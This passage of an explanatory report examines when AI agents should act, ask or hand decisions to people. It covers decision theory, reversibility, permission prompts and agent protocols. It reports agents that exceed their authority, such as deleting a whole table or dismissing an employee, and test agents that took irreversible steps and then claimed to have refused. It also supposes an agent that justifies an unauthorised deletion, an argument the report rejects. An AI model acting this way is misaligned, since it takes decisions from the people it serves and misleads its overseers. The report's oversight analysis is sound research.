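# When deployed AI agents need people to correct errors, supply context and make decisions

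## What agents stop for, and the kinds of correction point

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal someone has given it. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on almost the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). An agent's operator is the person who sets it to work, watches it and is responsible for the result.

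The loop starts when the model reads the operator's request and any files that came with it. The model then writes a request to use a tool, for instance to query a database or send an email. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The model reads the result, picks its next tool, and continues until it reaches the goal or something stops it.

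A turn is the work an agent does between a human message and its next stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, times turns this way, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A correction point is any moment when a person can correct the agent, give it information or make a decision for it.

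### Correction, context and decisions

Correction applies when the agent had what it needed and still went wrong, so somebody has to notice the mistake and say so. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an example from a catalogue of agent failures by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which probes AI systems for weaknesses. A user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record, and the agent deletes the whole database table. The wording was casual, but most colleagues would have understood it.

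Agents also need people to supply context, because an agent can reason well and still lack a fact it cannot look up. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of the request "give Sarah a bonus". The payroll tool needs an employee number, an amount and a reason. The request gives no amount or reason, and if the firm has two Sarahs, it does not identify the employee either. In the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic writes that Claude often knows little about the wider situation and cannot always check a claim or consult a colleague before acting. This gives reason to expect many such gaps. The passage is about an agent that comes across apparent fraud, but the same limits apply to a payroll run.

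The size of Sarah's bonus, on the other hand, may not have been decided yet, in which case no search of the company's files will turn it up. Some decisions belong to a person however well informed the agent is. The Microsoft catalogue also includes an HR agent that dismisses an employee when asked only for advice on managing poor performance. For Willison, the difference is that human staff can be held accountable and agents can't, and he quotes a 1979 IBM training slide: "A computer can never be held accountable". Better models may therefore not reduce the need for people to make decisions as much as they reduce the other needs. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and wider access to files leaves fewer facts out of reach, but neither gives an agent the standing to dismiss anyone.

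Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian sort pauses by what is missing before the agent's next action, and pair each gap with a remedy:

- A *specification gap* is a required input that nobody has supplied. The agent should ask for that input by name.
- An *authority gap* is a binding or high-impact step that nobody has explicitly approved. The agent should state the consequences and ask for approval.
- A *verification gap* is a state the agent cannot confirm, such as whether its last write succeeded. The agent should run one limited check and hand over to a person if the check does not resolve the matter.

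The scheme handles context and decisions well but errors only in part, because it covers only gaps that the agent or its harness can detect in advance. For example, an agent that has confidently filled a required field with the wrong value has no gap to report.

### Who starts the stop

An agent can stop itself when it meets a blocker, meaning a gap or contradiction in the task that it cannot resolve without asking. It may ask a clarification question because it lacks information or sees several readings of the task, or it may make a handoff, which transfers the task, or control over it, to a person. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a handoff to include what the agent tried, which condition it could not meet and what the person now has to decide. An agent can stop in these ways only if it recognises that something is missing.

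People can also step in without being asked. An interruption stops the agent before its turn has ended. Pushback comes afterwards, as a correction, a rejection or a report that the result does not work. In a takeover, the person does part of the job. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) illustrates the range with a car that parks itself. A driver who sees preschoolers coming pauses the car and lets it resume once they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, the driver may take the wheel instead, which demands more mental effort. Changing the distance at which the car turns, for this one manoeuvre, demands more still. Herrmann treats all of these interventions as exceptions and holds that a system that routinely needs them should be replaced or reconfigured.

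In Anthropic's coding agent logs, Claude most often stopped to offer users a choice between approaches, while users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections.

Other stops are built into the product and happen regardless of what the model has concluded. A person may have to approve a single action through a permission prompt, approve the whole plan before work starts, or review the finished work before anyone relies on it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that combines several of these stops. A user buying museum tickets can edit the plan so that the agent prefers the museum's own site, take over the browser if the agent struggles, and approve the payment. But if the agent picks tickets for the wrong day, the user has to notice the mistake before they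 can use any of these controls to correct it.

Operators can settle some of this beforehand. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, calls for a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause. OpenAI warns against making the scope too narrow, since people who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

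### One migration, three problems

Suppose a small company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The old database has a "credit" column, which holds the amounts the company owes to customers who have overpaid. The agent mistakes these amounts for credit limits and copies them into the new column for credit limits. This is an error, because the old invoicing code shows what the column means.

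Two of the accounts have different surnames and addresses but belong to one family that shares a discount. The bookkeeper knows this, but nobody wrote it down.

The company pays every month to keep the old records, and someone must decide whether the agent may delete them. That decision depends on tax rules, open disputes with customers and how much risk the owner will accept.

| Correction point | Misread "credit" column | Family with two accounts | Deletion of old records | Cost to the operator |
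|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Catches it if the plan shows where each column goes | Catches it only if the reader happens to think of shared accounts | Catches it if the plan mentions deletion | One careful reading, with no results yet to look at |
| Clarification question | Misses it, since the agent sees nothing to ask | Catches it if the data hold a hint, such as a shared phone number | Catches it if the agent treats deletion as an open question | A short answer, and a delay if the operator is away |
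| Permission prompt | Probably misses it among many similar writes | Misses it | Catches it if the prompt names what will go | Seconds each time, and duller attention after many |
| Interruption | Catches it if the operator is watching the values | Catches it if the operator knows the family | Works only if the operator is quick | Steady watching, and a half-finished job to sort out |
| Takeover | Lets the operator fix the column by hand | Lets the operator link the accounts by hand | Leaves the choice with the operator | The operator's own working time |
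| Handoff | Misses it | Helps only if the agent has seen the hint | Puts the choice before the owner | Reading up on the state of the job |
| Review of finished work | Catches it if the reviewer compares rows with the old database | Catches it if the bookkeeper is the reviewer | Comes too late | A long check, much of it on correct records |
| Pushback | Catches it once orders or invoices look wrong | Catches it once the family misses its discount | Comes too late | Rework, and perhaps an apology to customers |

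The misread column is difficult because the agent doesn't detect the error and won't stop to ask about it. The stops that help are those where a person who knows what the values should be looks at the real ones. The bookkeeper would see that a credit limit of €12.40 is absurd, but the IT colleague who started the agent might not.

The case of the family's accounts also depends on who is present. If the operator has never heard of the family, more permission prompts won't reveal that its accounts belong together, but one question to the bookkeeper about related accounts probably would. Deletion is easier to guard against because the harness can require approval before every delete command, without relying on the model's judgement.

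Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and pointed out that how well a stop control works depends on how the system handles work already in progress. The system might abort at once or finish the current step, and it may need a safe way to roll back. If an operator halts the migration at record 2,000 of 4,000, the database is left half filled, and staff may already have started using it.

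### Why timing depends on reversibility

When an action is reversible, meaning someone can undo its effects with little effort, it matters fairly little whether a person reviews it before or after it happens. If the old database still exists, fixing the wrong credit limits may take an afternoon, because someone can correct the column and run the copy again. But if the agent has deleted the old records and nobody kept a copy, there is nothing left to copy from, even if the bookkeeper reports the error the same day.

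Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a true undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change, so even a perfect backup can't undo an email that customers have already read.

On this basis Waghmare and Sufi grade actions in five classes, each with a suggested policy:

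- *No effect*, such as reading the old database: the agent acts freely.
- *Restorable*, such as editing a private file after saving a copy: the agent acts, then notifies.
- *Compensable*, where a further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known and limited cost: the agent asks, or draws on a budget that someone approved earlier.
- *Hard to recover*, such as changing access rights: the agent asks every time.
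- *Irreversible*, such as disclosure to outsiders or destruction without a copy: the agent never acts on its own.

An agent's actions can also become harder to undo over time. In one of their experiments, Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table in a small database, then added a row to represent somebody's later work. Undoing the creation by dropping the table returned the database to its original state, but also deleted the later row. A guard that checked for later changes blocked the drop and preserved the row. They tested this on only two synthetic cases, which show that the problem can happen but not how often. In the migration, the operator can safely wipe the new database on the evening of the move, but by Thursday staff have entered new customers, and wiping it would delete their records. Errors also spread in the meantime. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that an agent builds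 later steps on an early assumption it never checked, and usually leaves no record of having made it.

Sometimes it is better to change the action than to add a stop. OpenAI says a model asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead. It also recommends backups and dry runs before irreversible steps. If the company in the example kept the old database as a read-only archive for a year, late corrections would regain most of their value.

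The order of steps matters as well. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of tests for whether agents know when not to act, includes a task in which a travel agent must cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that it can rebook before it cancels. Some agents in the tests took the irreversible step first and then claimed to have refused. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate against such mistakes, which blocks a tool call if it finds no acceptable sequence of actions to reverse that call. The gate relies on a hand-written catalogue of which actions reverse which, so people can inspect its assumptions, but these may still be wrong.

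Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls, which all came from one company's models, and nearly half were for software engineering, so the share could be quite different in a hospital or a bank. Still, at that rate, agents could probably ask before every irreversible action without interrupting people often.

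Irreversibility should not be the only reason for an agent to stop. Waghmare and Sufi note that even an action that can be corrected later may do serious harm first, as wrongly refusing an order might. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four further grounds for stopping: effects on other people or outside systems, low confidence about what the user meant, high cost, and actions the agent has not taken before in that setting.

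Evidence on how well these stops work comes from several sources. Researchers can use theory to work out when a question is worth asking, and design documents show where companies place the stops. Benchmarks test whether agents ask when they lack information, while experiments test whether people catch agents' errors. Usage logs record when operators step in, but seldom what they missed. Studies of operators, field reports and incident records cover workplaces and failures that the logs leave out. Most of the data come from coding agents, and code is easier to test and restore than much of what agents now handle.

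## Theory: when an agent should act, ask or hand over

In decision theory, an agent deciding whether to ask its operator a question weighs the operator's time against a better chance of doing the right thing. The idea is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar.

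LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user wanted a calendar entry for a message. It then opened the calendar and filled in the appointment, asked the user about it, or did nothing. Horvitz gave each option two values, one for a user who wants the help and one for a user who doesn't. An option's expected utility is the average of its two values, weighted by their probabilities, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility.

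Suppose, using invented numbers, that opening the calendar saves 12 seconds if the user wants it and wastes 4 if not, while asking first saves 8 seconds if the user wants it and wastes 1 if not. If the user wants help with probability p, acting saves an expected 12p − 4(1 − p) seconds and asking saves 8p − (1 − p). Doing nothing saves zero. Asking is better than doing nothing when p exceeds 1/9, and acting is better than asking when p exceeds 3/7. LookOut should therefore do nothing below about 11%, ask between 11% and 43%, and act above that.

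These thresholds shift with the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, so the program should require more confidence before it acts. Horvitz let users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. Doing nothing also leaves the other options open. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, count the option to watch longer and step in later as part of the value of staying silent.

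### A rule for an agent that already has a task

An agent today usually starts with a request, so doing nothing is rarely the best option. It also has a best guess about how to proceed, and has to choose between acting on that guess and asking first. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the guess is right
- L, the loss if the agent acts on a wrong guess
- r, the chance that the person's answer prevents that loss
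- c, the cost of the interruption

If the agent acts, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the operator pays c for certain, and the loss still occurs when the guess was wrong and the answer fails to correct it. Asking is cheaper when

c + (1 − p)(1 − r)L < (1 − p)L,

which simplifies to

r(1 − p)L > c.

This assumes that an answer never spoils a right guess.

Suppose a wrong guess takes 60 minutes to repair, a question takes 4 minutes of the operator's time, and an answer prevents the error 95% of the time. An agent that is 90% sure of its guess should ask, because asking saves an expected 0.95 × 0.10 × 60 = 5.7 minutes of repairs, more than the 4 minutes the question takes. At 95% confidence, the expected saving falls to 2.85 minutes, so the agent should act. The break-even point is about 93% confidence.

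When the agent's guess is right 90% of the time, asking saves only 1.7 minutes on average. That saving can easily disappear if answers sometimes spoil right guesses. A hurried operator may misread the question or misremember the facts. If an answer spoils a right guess with probability s, at the same loss L, the agent should ask only when [r(1 − p) − sp]L > c. Even a small s matters because nine guesses in ten are right. With s = 0.05, the left side falls from 5.7 minutes to 3, which is below c, so the agent should act without asking.

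The rule also covers permission prompts and reviews, where r is the chance that the person notices the problem and stops it. Willison reports that in a controlled study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. With r = 0.136 and p = 0.90, a four-minute stop is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would waste more than about 294 minutes.

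| Chance that the guess is right | Smallest loss that justifies a 4-minute stop, attentive person (r = 0.95) | The same, inattentive reviewer (r = 0.136) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 minutes | 147 minutes |
| 90% | 42 minutes | 294 minutes |
| 95% | 84 minutes | 588 minutes |
| 99% | 421 minutes | 2,941 minutes |

Permission prompts take seconds rather than minutes, so they can be worthwhile for smaller losses. If a prompt takes five seconds, the inattentive reviewer's check at p = 0.90 is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about six minutes. But r and c are linked, because someone who spends five seconds on a prompt will probably catch less than someone who spends four minutes. If frequent prompts also reduce attention, each added prompt makes the others less valuable.

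### What a particular question is worth

The rule applies to a question the agent has already chosen, but an agent can usually think of several. Decision theorists compare them by the value of information, which is how much better the agent's best decision becomes, on average, once it has the answer.

Say a traveller wants a flight to London, and the agent estimates a 70% chance that they want a morning flight and a 30% chance that they want an evening one. If the right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, booking the morning flight now has an expected value of 7. Asking about the time raises that to 10, so the question is worth 3, minus the burden of asking it. A question about meals may resolve as much uncertainty, but it is worth nothing if the answer would not change the booking.

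Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this into a procedure for language models. The model assigns a probability b(θ) to each possible reading θ of the request. If action a has utility U(θ, a) under that reading, acting now is worth

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ)U(θ, a).

For each candidate question, the model predicts the possible answers, then revises its probabilities and recalculates V for each answer. The value of the question is the average of these new values minus V(b). The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value. It asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is above zero.

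Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on animal guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping with vague requests. They compared it with simpler policies, including agents that kept asking until their stated confidence passed a threshold. The procedure matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It had an advantage where stakes differed, because a fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for them. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the agent using the procedure asked about patients for longer.

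The procedure did badly when the penalty for asking was high. In one series of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question, but trailed by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should not do worse than one that never asks. The model's estimates probably overstated how much the answers would help, though chance may have contributed. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals.

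They also gave every question the same penalty, although the tenth interruption of an afternoon may well disrupt a person more than the first. The timing of a question matters too. Horvitz found that users wanted more time with long emails before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those emails.

### When the person may not reply

An agent that hands a decision to a person risks getting no response. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reports this problem in Electric Elves, a system of agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California for over six months. Each researcher had an agent that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and offered its user as a speaker. If an agent asked whether its user would be late and then waited for an answer, a user without a phone signal could hold up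 the whole meeting. But an agent that never asked often lacked the information to decide well.

Scerri and colleagues instead had the agents plan a sequence of transfers of control. One such strategy, H(5)A, gives the user five minutes to decide and lets the agent decide if the user hasn't. An agent can also postpone the meeting to give the user more time, which inconveniences the other attendees but may do less harm than a bad decision. The agent compares the expected value of these sequences, given how likely the user is to respond and how much the delay would harm the team.

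Unreliable replies also change the simple rule. If the operator answers only half of the messages in time, the benefit of asking at p = 0.90 drops from 5.7 minutes to 2.85. The message is then no longer worth sending if it is equally disruptive whether or not the operator answers in time.

Taking over after five minutes makes sense for a meeting, but not for deleting old customer records, which the agent should leave alone while it carries on with something else. Users of Electric Elves wanted some guarantees of this kind, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let users forbid an action or insist on deciding for themselves in particular circumstances. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes extending such constraints to modern agents, and adds that greater autonomy should not replace the limits a user has chosen.

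### Many agents, one person

Operators increasingly run several agents at once, so answering one agent can keep the others waiting. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a batch of tasks with one person available to answer the agents' questions. Each task has its own agent, which is missing one piece of information. In their main example, agents handle purchases for a procurement manager, and one might not know the longest delivery time the manager will accept.

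In each period, an agent can search old records for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as calculating delivered prices. It can also put a question in the manager's queue and carry on searching or working. If a search succeeds before the manager replies, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. Every search, question and answer has a cost, and so does every period a task remains unfinished.

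Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records hold the information, and a search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after four failures, 4%. An agent with no other work left can therefore decide what to do by counting its failures. With one set of penalties, Wang and colleagues find that the agent should ask at once if the penalty for sending a question is small, then keep searching while the manager is away until five searches have failed. If the penalty for sending a question is very large, it should ask only after six failures.

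An agent with other work to do can be better off asking the manager sooner, because the manager can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would use the agent's own time. In one example, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also raise this chance, while slightly lowering the total cost, from 3.60 to 3.55. The number of questions agents ask is therefore a poor measure of how well they use a person's time.

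The order in which a manager should answer agents' questions depends on all the tasks in the queue. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose missing information is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose missing information probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a third task, C, which only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free for C. A priority score calculated for each task separately can't give the right order in both cases.

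Calculating the best plan for a large batch takes too long, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest expected cost V(i) of each task if that task had the manager to itself, and the lowest cost V(i, j) of each pair if the two shared the manager. The difference,

V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j),

is what the two tasks cost each other by sharing. For example, suppose two tasks can proceed only with the manager's answer, waiting costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other, and the manager is available half the time. The cheaper task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing costs 2. The policy adds these amounts to the separate costs to estimate the future cost of the whole batch. Each period, it chooses the searches, work and questions that minimise the immediate cost plus that estimate.

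The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information, and costs at most twice the optimum when no search can succeed. Wang and colleagues give no general guarantee for larger batches in which searches may still succeed. But in 864 simulated batches of three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more at worst. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once and then asking.

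Accounting for the queue brought a smaller gain. A simpler policy that made a sensible choice for each agent but ignored the others cost only about 1% more in the small batches, although with 48 tasks the saving from accounting for the queue reached 12%. Wang and colleagues also tried four-task batches with agents built on gpt-6.1-sol and a scripted manager. When searches were expensive and the manager was rarely available, the queue-aware policy saved 11% on average over the simpler one, though results varied widely across the ten batches. It saved nothing when searches were equally expensive but the manager was always available.

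Agents in this model are not allowed to act on a guess, and the manager's answers are always right. The simple rule allows for both guesses and wrong answers, but the model shows that the rule's c should include the delay to other agents as well as the operator's time. If answering one agent takes the operator 4 minutes and delays another agent's work by an amount worth 2 minutes, c is 6 minutes. At p = 0.90, asking is worth only 5.7 minutes, so the agent should act without asking.

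### Limiting missed support

An operator may not have good estimates of L or the cost of delay. With the method in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), the operator instead chooses what share of missed-support cases to tolerate. Support can be a person's help, a tool or extra data, and the agent misses it when it acts alone although support would have improved the result. The method tries to call for support as seldom as possible within the operator's limit.

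Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the chance that support would improve the result exceeds a threshold. In the simple rule, that chance is r(1 − p) and the threshold is c/L, which is about 0.067 in the worked example. In their method, the tolerated miss rate determines the threshold.

The method gives each case a score and asks for support whenever the score is above a threshold. Because an agent learns whether support would have helped only by asking for it, the method also asks in a random fraction of the cases below the threshold, say one in ten. If support helps in one of these spot checks, the method lowers the threshold sharply, because each check represents about ten similar cases. If support helps in a case above the threshold, the method raises the threshold slightly. These adjustments steer the miss rate towards the target. If the scores are poor,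 the agent asks more often, but the guarantee on the miss rate still holds.

After N cases in which support would have helped, the miss rate exceeds the target by at most

(1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 ln(4/δ)/(3μN),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here μ is the fraction of spot checks and η controls how far the threshold moves each time. The guarantee requires no assumptions about which cases arrive or in what order, but it tightens slowly. With μ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the possible excess is about 69 percentage points after 1,000 helpful cases and still about 20 after 10,000. A small company might never reach that number.

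Kiyani and colleagues tested the method in four settings with three language models and compared it with letting each model decide for itself when to ask. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its last column, calculated from their figures, is the miss rate of an agent that asks equally often but at random.

| Setting | Support available | Support would have helped | Model asked | Helpful cases missed | Missed if asking at random |
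|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Further history, examination findings and lab results | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Questions about tables | Database queries | 19.0% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 54.3% |
| Household robot plans | Object locations and the resident's constraints | 51.4% | 63.2% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Competition mathematics | Hints from a stronger model | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |

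In diagnosis, the model was no better than chance at choosing when to ask for help. In mathematics it chose better, but it asked for help on 65% of the problems when help would have made the difference in only 4%. Kiyani and colleagues then set their method's target miss rate to match each model's own and compared how often the method and the model asked. The method asked less often than the model in all 12 combinations of model and setting when it learned its scores from the text of the task, but it sometimes asked more often when it relied only on the model's stated confidence.

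These tests show that an outside check can choose when to ask better than some models do, but the models were much weaker than those now in use, and no real people answered the questions. The targets were also lax, since one model on its own missed 71% of the mathematics cases where asking would have helped. The method treats all misses equally, so failing to ask about a date format counts as much as failing to ask about a deletion. An operator could set a separate limit for serious actions, but these are rarer, so the guarantee would take even longer to become useful.

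### When the inputs are wrong

The simple rule depends on a good estimate of the agent's accuracy. Suppose an agent is 95% sure but right only 85% of the time. It calculates that asking is worth 2.85 minutes and acts without asking, when asking is really worth 8.55 minutes. Benchmarks are needed to show whether current models are calibrated well enough to avoid this. The theory's best defence is that miscalibration doesn't always change the decision. If asking and errors take up as much time as before, an agent that is 80% sure but right 60% of the time should ask whichever figure it uses.

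That defence doesn't help with an error like the misread "credit" column in the database migration, where the agent may be almost certain and still wrong. Spot checks might catch such an error because they don't depend on the agent having doubts. But checking one action in ten finds at most about a tenth of these errors.

Losses are hard to estimate too. A rough figure is often enough. At p = 0.95, the operator in the worked example only needs to know whether the loss from a mistake would be more or less than 84 minutes. Rare disasters are harder to handle because they can dominate the average. If 99 wrong guesses in 100 each lose an hour but the hundredth loses 200 hours, the average loss is about three hours, and an agent that assumes one hour will ask too seldom. Tang and colleagues would handle this with a separate rule that excludes any action whose chance of severe harm exceeds a fixed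 limit, however good its average result, though someone still has to estimate that chance.

The theory also requires somebody who knows the answer. In the migration, the IT colleague who started the agent may never have heard of the family that shares a discount. The value of r depends on the person, so the agent should consider whom to ask. Suppose a mistake would lose two hours and the agent is 90% sure. Asking the colleague, with r = 0.2, takes 2 minutes and saves a net 0.4 minutes on average. Asking the bookkeeper, with r = 0.95, takes 6 minutes and saves a net 5.4.

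People often don't know what they want until they see a result, so a draft may be more useful than a question. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

### Accuracy and the right to decide

As p approaches 1, the simple rule gives an agent no reason to ask. That is sensible for choosing a column heading. But as *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) puts it, "Confidence cannot substitute for authority", so an agent should still ask about decisions that belong to a person, such as dismissing an employee or deleting a company's old records.

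People seem to draw this distinction themselves. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent and found that they regretted delegating because of actions they had not authorised rather than incorrect output. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgements about how much work an AI should do and who should make the important decisions.

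A sufficiently confident agent can still act without permission even if L includes a loss for doing so, as a defender of expected utility could propose. Suppose an unauthorised deletion counts as a loss of 10,000 minutes, but the agent is 99.99% sure that the owner would agree. The expected loss is one minute, so the agent deletes the records rather than take four minutes of the owner's time by asking.

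Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a hard constraint. Their agent keeps a record of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when, separate from its beliefs about what the user wants. Only a verified act of consent or withdrawal changes that record, so the agent cannot add a permission just because past behaviour suggests the user would probably agree. The agent compares expected utilities only among permitted actions, though it may ask the user for a permission it lacks.

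Hard constraints still depend on accuracy, because someone has to write the permissions and the agent has to interpret them. For example, an operator who says "clean up the old system" may or may not be authorising deletion. An agent can take the narrower reading and ask about the rest, but it will then ask more questions.

Asking a person for approval doesn't guarantee that they make the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which examines AI support for decisions in organisations, draws on the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority tends to go to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An owner who sees only the agent's recommendation and an approve button may have little real authority, so the request should also set out the alternatives.

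People can sometimes delegate a whole class of such decisions instead of making them one at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a person should delegate to an agent that is more accurate but doesn't fully share the person's values. Delegating every decision requires near-perfect agreement on values, but delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement if the agent's better information makes up for the difference. For instance, the owner might allow the agent to delete any record that the tax rules no longer require and that isn't involved in an open dispute. Whether a record meets those conditions is a question of fact, so the agent can again weigh r(1 − p)L against c.

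## How deployed systems are built to stop for people

Developers' documentation shows how a company intends its agents to stop for people, and surveys show what builders say they do, but neither shows whether stopping prevents harm. For example, a manual may state that an agent asks before it deletes files, but the person it asks may approve without reading the request. Official rules are even further from practice, because they set out what firms ought to build.

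### What happens during a pause

In the database migration, suppose the agent is ready to delete the old customer records and the harness requires the owner's approval. The pause then has four steps:

1. The harness holds the action. The model has written its request to delete the records, but the harness does not carry it out yet.
2. The harness saves the state of the job, including the conversation so far, the completed steps and the action that is waiting.
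3. The harness notifies a person, with a dialog box if the operator is at the screen or a message if not.
4. The person's answer goes back to the model as input. After an approval, the harness deletes the records and the model reads the result. After a refusal, the model reads the refusal and chooses another step.

Some firms have built their own approval steps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. The prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine ones, about 90% of the total. Sensitive actions went to a person for review in Slack.

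Saving the state matters most when an answer takes hours, because a program that only waits will lose its place if the computer restarts. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, saves the state at the pause. Once the person answers, it reruns the paused step from the beginning with the answer filled in. If that step emailed customers before it paused, it will email them again, so developers have to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

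The records can also change while the agent waits. If the agent asks in the morning and the owner approves in the evening, staff may have corrected some of the old records in between, and the new database won't have those corrections. A well-designed harness would check the records again before acting on the approval.

### How protocols carry a question

Agents often use tools from other companies, so a question for the user may have to pass between programs by different developers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. In MCP, the program that provides a tool is the server, and the part of the application that connects to it is the client. When a server needs something from the user, it sends the client a request called an elicitation.

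MCP's version of 28 July 2026 changed how this works. Until then, as Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains, the server sent its question while the agent's original request stayed open. Under the new rules, which Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) calls a breaking change, the server ends the exchange and the client starts it again later. In the migration, it would go like this:

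1. The agent calls the tool that deletes records.
2. The server replies that it needs a confirmation, and can attach a token that records how far it got.
3. The client shows the question to the owner.
4. The client repeats the original call, with the owner's answer and the token attached.
5. The server deletes the records and returns the result.

The server therefore doesn't have to store anything while the owner is in a meeting. The new version no longer supports the old way of requesting input, so developers whose tools use it have to rewrite them.

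Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets a user accept, decline or cancel a server's request. A request counts as cancelled if the user closes the dialog box or presses Escape, or if the page fails to load. The server might offer an alternative after a refusal, but a cancelled request leaves the decision open, so the server might ask again later. Without this distinction, a server that asked whether to delete old records could mistake a stray keystroke for the user's decision to keep them.

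Servers can ask users for information through a form or a web address. Forms are limited by design to text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. Servers must not use them for passwords or payment details, because the client sees everything the user enters. Instead, the server sends the user to a separate web page, so that the secrets never reach the model. An "accept" response then means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check whether they finished the payment.

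A form can also come with suggested answers filled in. This saves time but makes a wrong suggestion easy to accept. If the agent wrongly suggested putting the old "credit" column under "credit limit", a hurried operator could confirm the mistake with one click.

MCP does not specify how a question appears on the screen or which actions require one, so two products can both support elicitation but stop at different moments. The tool's server also sends the question, rather than the agent. A deletion tool can detect that a confirmation is missing, but it has no access to the agent's uncertainty about whether two accounts belong to one family. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects agents to code editors and similar programs, covers questions from the agent itself. According to Agent Client Protocol's *Elicitation stabilized* (2026), the protocol's rules for these questions became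 stable on 24 July 2026, with the same choice between forms and web pages.

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google launched with other companies, lets one agent give a task to another. The calling program can read the task's state. A VIPS guide to the protocol describes the state "input-required", in which the agent pauses, asks a question and resumes once the caller answers. Because a task may take hours, the caller can disconnect and return later with the same task number.

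According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, a task in version 1.0 has one of nine states. The new version renamed these states, so "input-required" became TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED. A program that checks only for the old name may not detect that an agent is waiting for an answer.

The caller in Agent2Agent may itself be an agent. If the migration agent asks whether it may delete the old records, the calling agent could answer without telling the owner. It can reasonably supply a missing date format, which it may well know. But it needs a rule requiring it to pass questions on when the decision belongs to the owner, and the "input-required" state does not include one.

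### The stops in Claude Code

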